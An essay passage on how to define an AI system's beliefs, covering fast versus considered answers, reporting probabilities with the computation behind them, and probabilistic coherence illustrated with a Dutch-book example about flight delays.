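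The fast answer is a good candidate for the system's belief because it guides most of what the system does. An agent that takes thousands of small steps can't reason at length about each one. The considered answer is also a candidate because it usually draws on more of the system's knowledge and would guide a decision that the system had time to think about. The exact posterior is harder to count as a belief if the system never computes it, since counting it would imply that anyone who knows the rules of chess already believes the correct evaluation of every position.

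For predicting behavior, it is more useful to report a belief with the amount of computation behind it, such as 27% immediately and 66% after one step. This matters when people question an AI about its conduct. Suppose an agent deletes a file, and someone later asks whether that was risky. The agent reasons for a minute and answers yes, but it may not have represented the risk at all when it deleted the file. A better test would recreate the original context, give the agent equally little time to reason, and check its estimate of the risk.

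The choice also affects whether a system's beliefs are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. Suppose a network gives a 20% probability that a flight will be delayed and, in answer to a separate question, a 25% probability that it will be delayed by snow. A delay caused by snow can't be more likely than a delay of any kind. If the system treats its probabilities as fair prices, a bookmaker can sell it a ticket for 0.25 that pays 1 if snow delays the flight, and buy a ticket from it for 0.20 that pays 1 after any delay. The bookmaker gains at least 0.05, because whenever the first ticket pays, the second does too.

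Losses of this kind are a standard reason to expect capable agents to become coherent. But an amortized system answers each question in a separate pass, and nothing in a pass ensures that the answer is consistent with the system's answers to other questions. Reasoning can repair a conflict between two answers if both questions come up together, but a system with a million such beliefs has about 500 billion pairs to compare, and some conflicts appear only among three or more beliefs. Competition would tend to remove the inconsistencies that opponents find and exploit, while the others could remain indefinitely.

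Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy either. A system that calculates perfectly from a wrong world model is still coherent. In the flight example, the system could protect itself from the bookmaker by either raising the first probability to 25% or lowering the second to 20%. Only evidence about flights and snow can show which change brings it closer to the truth.
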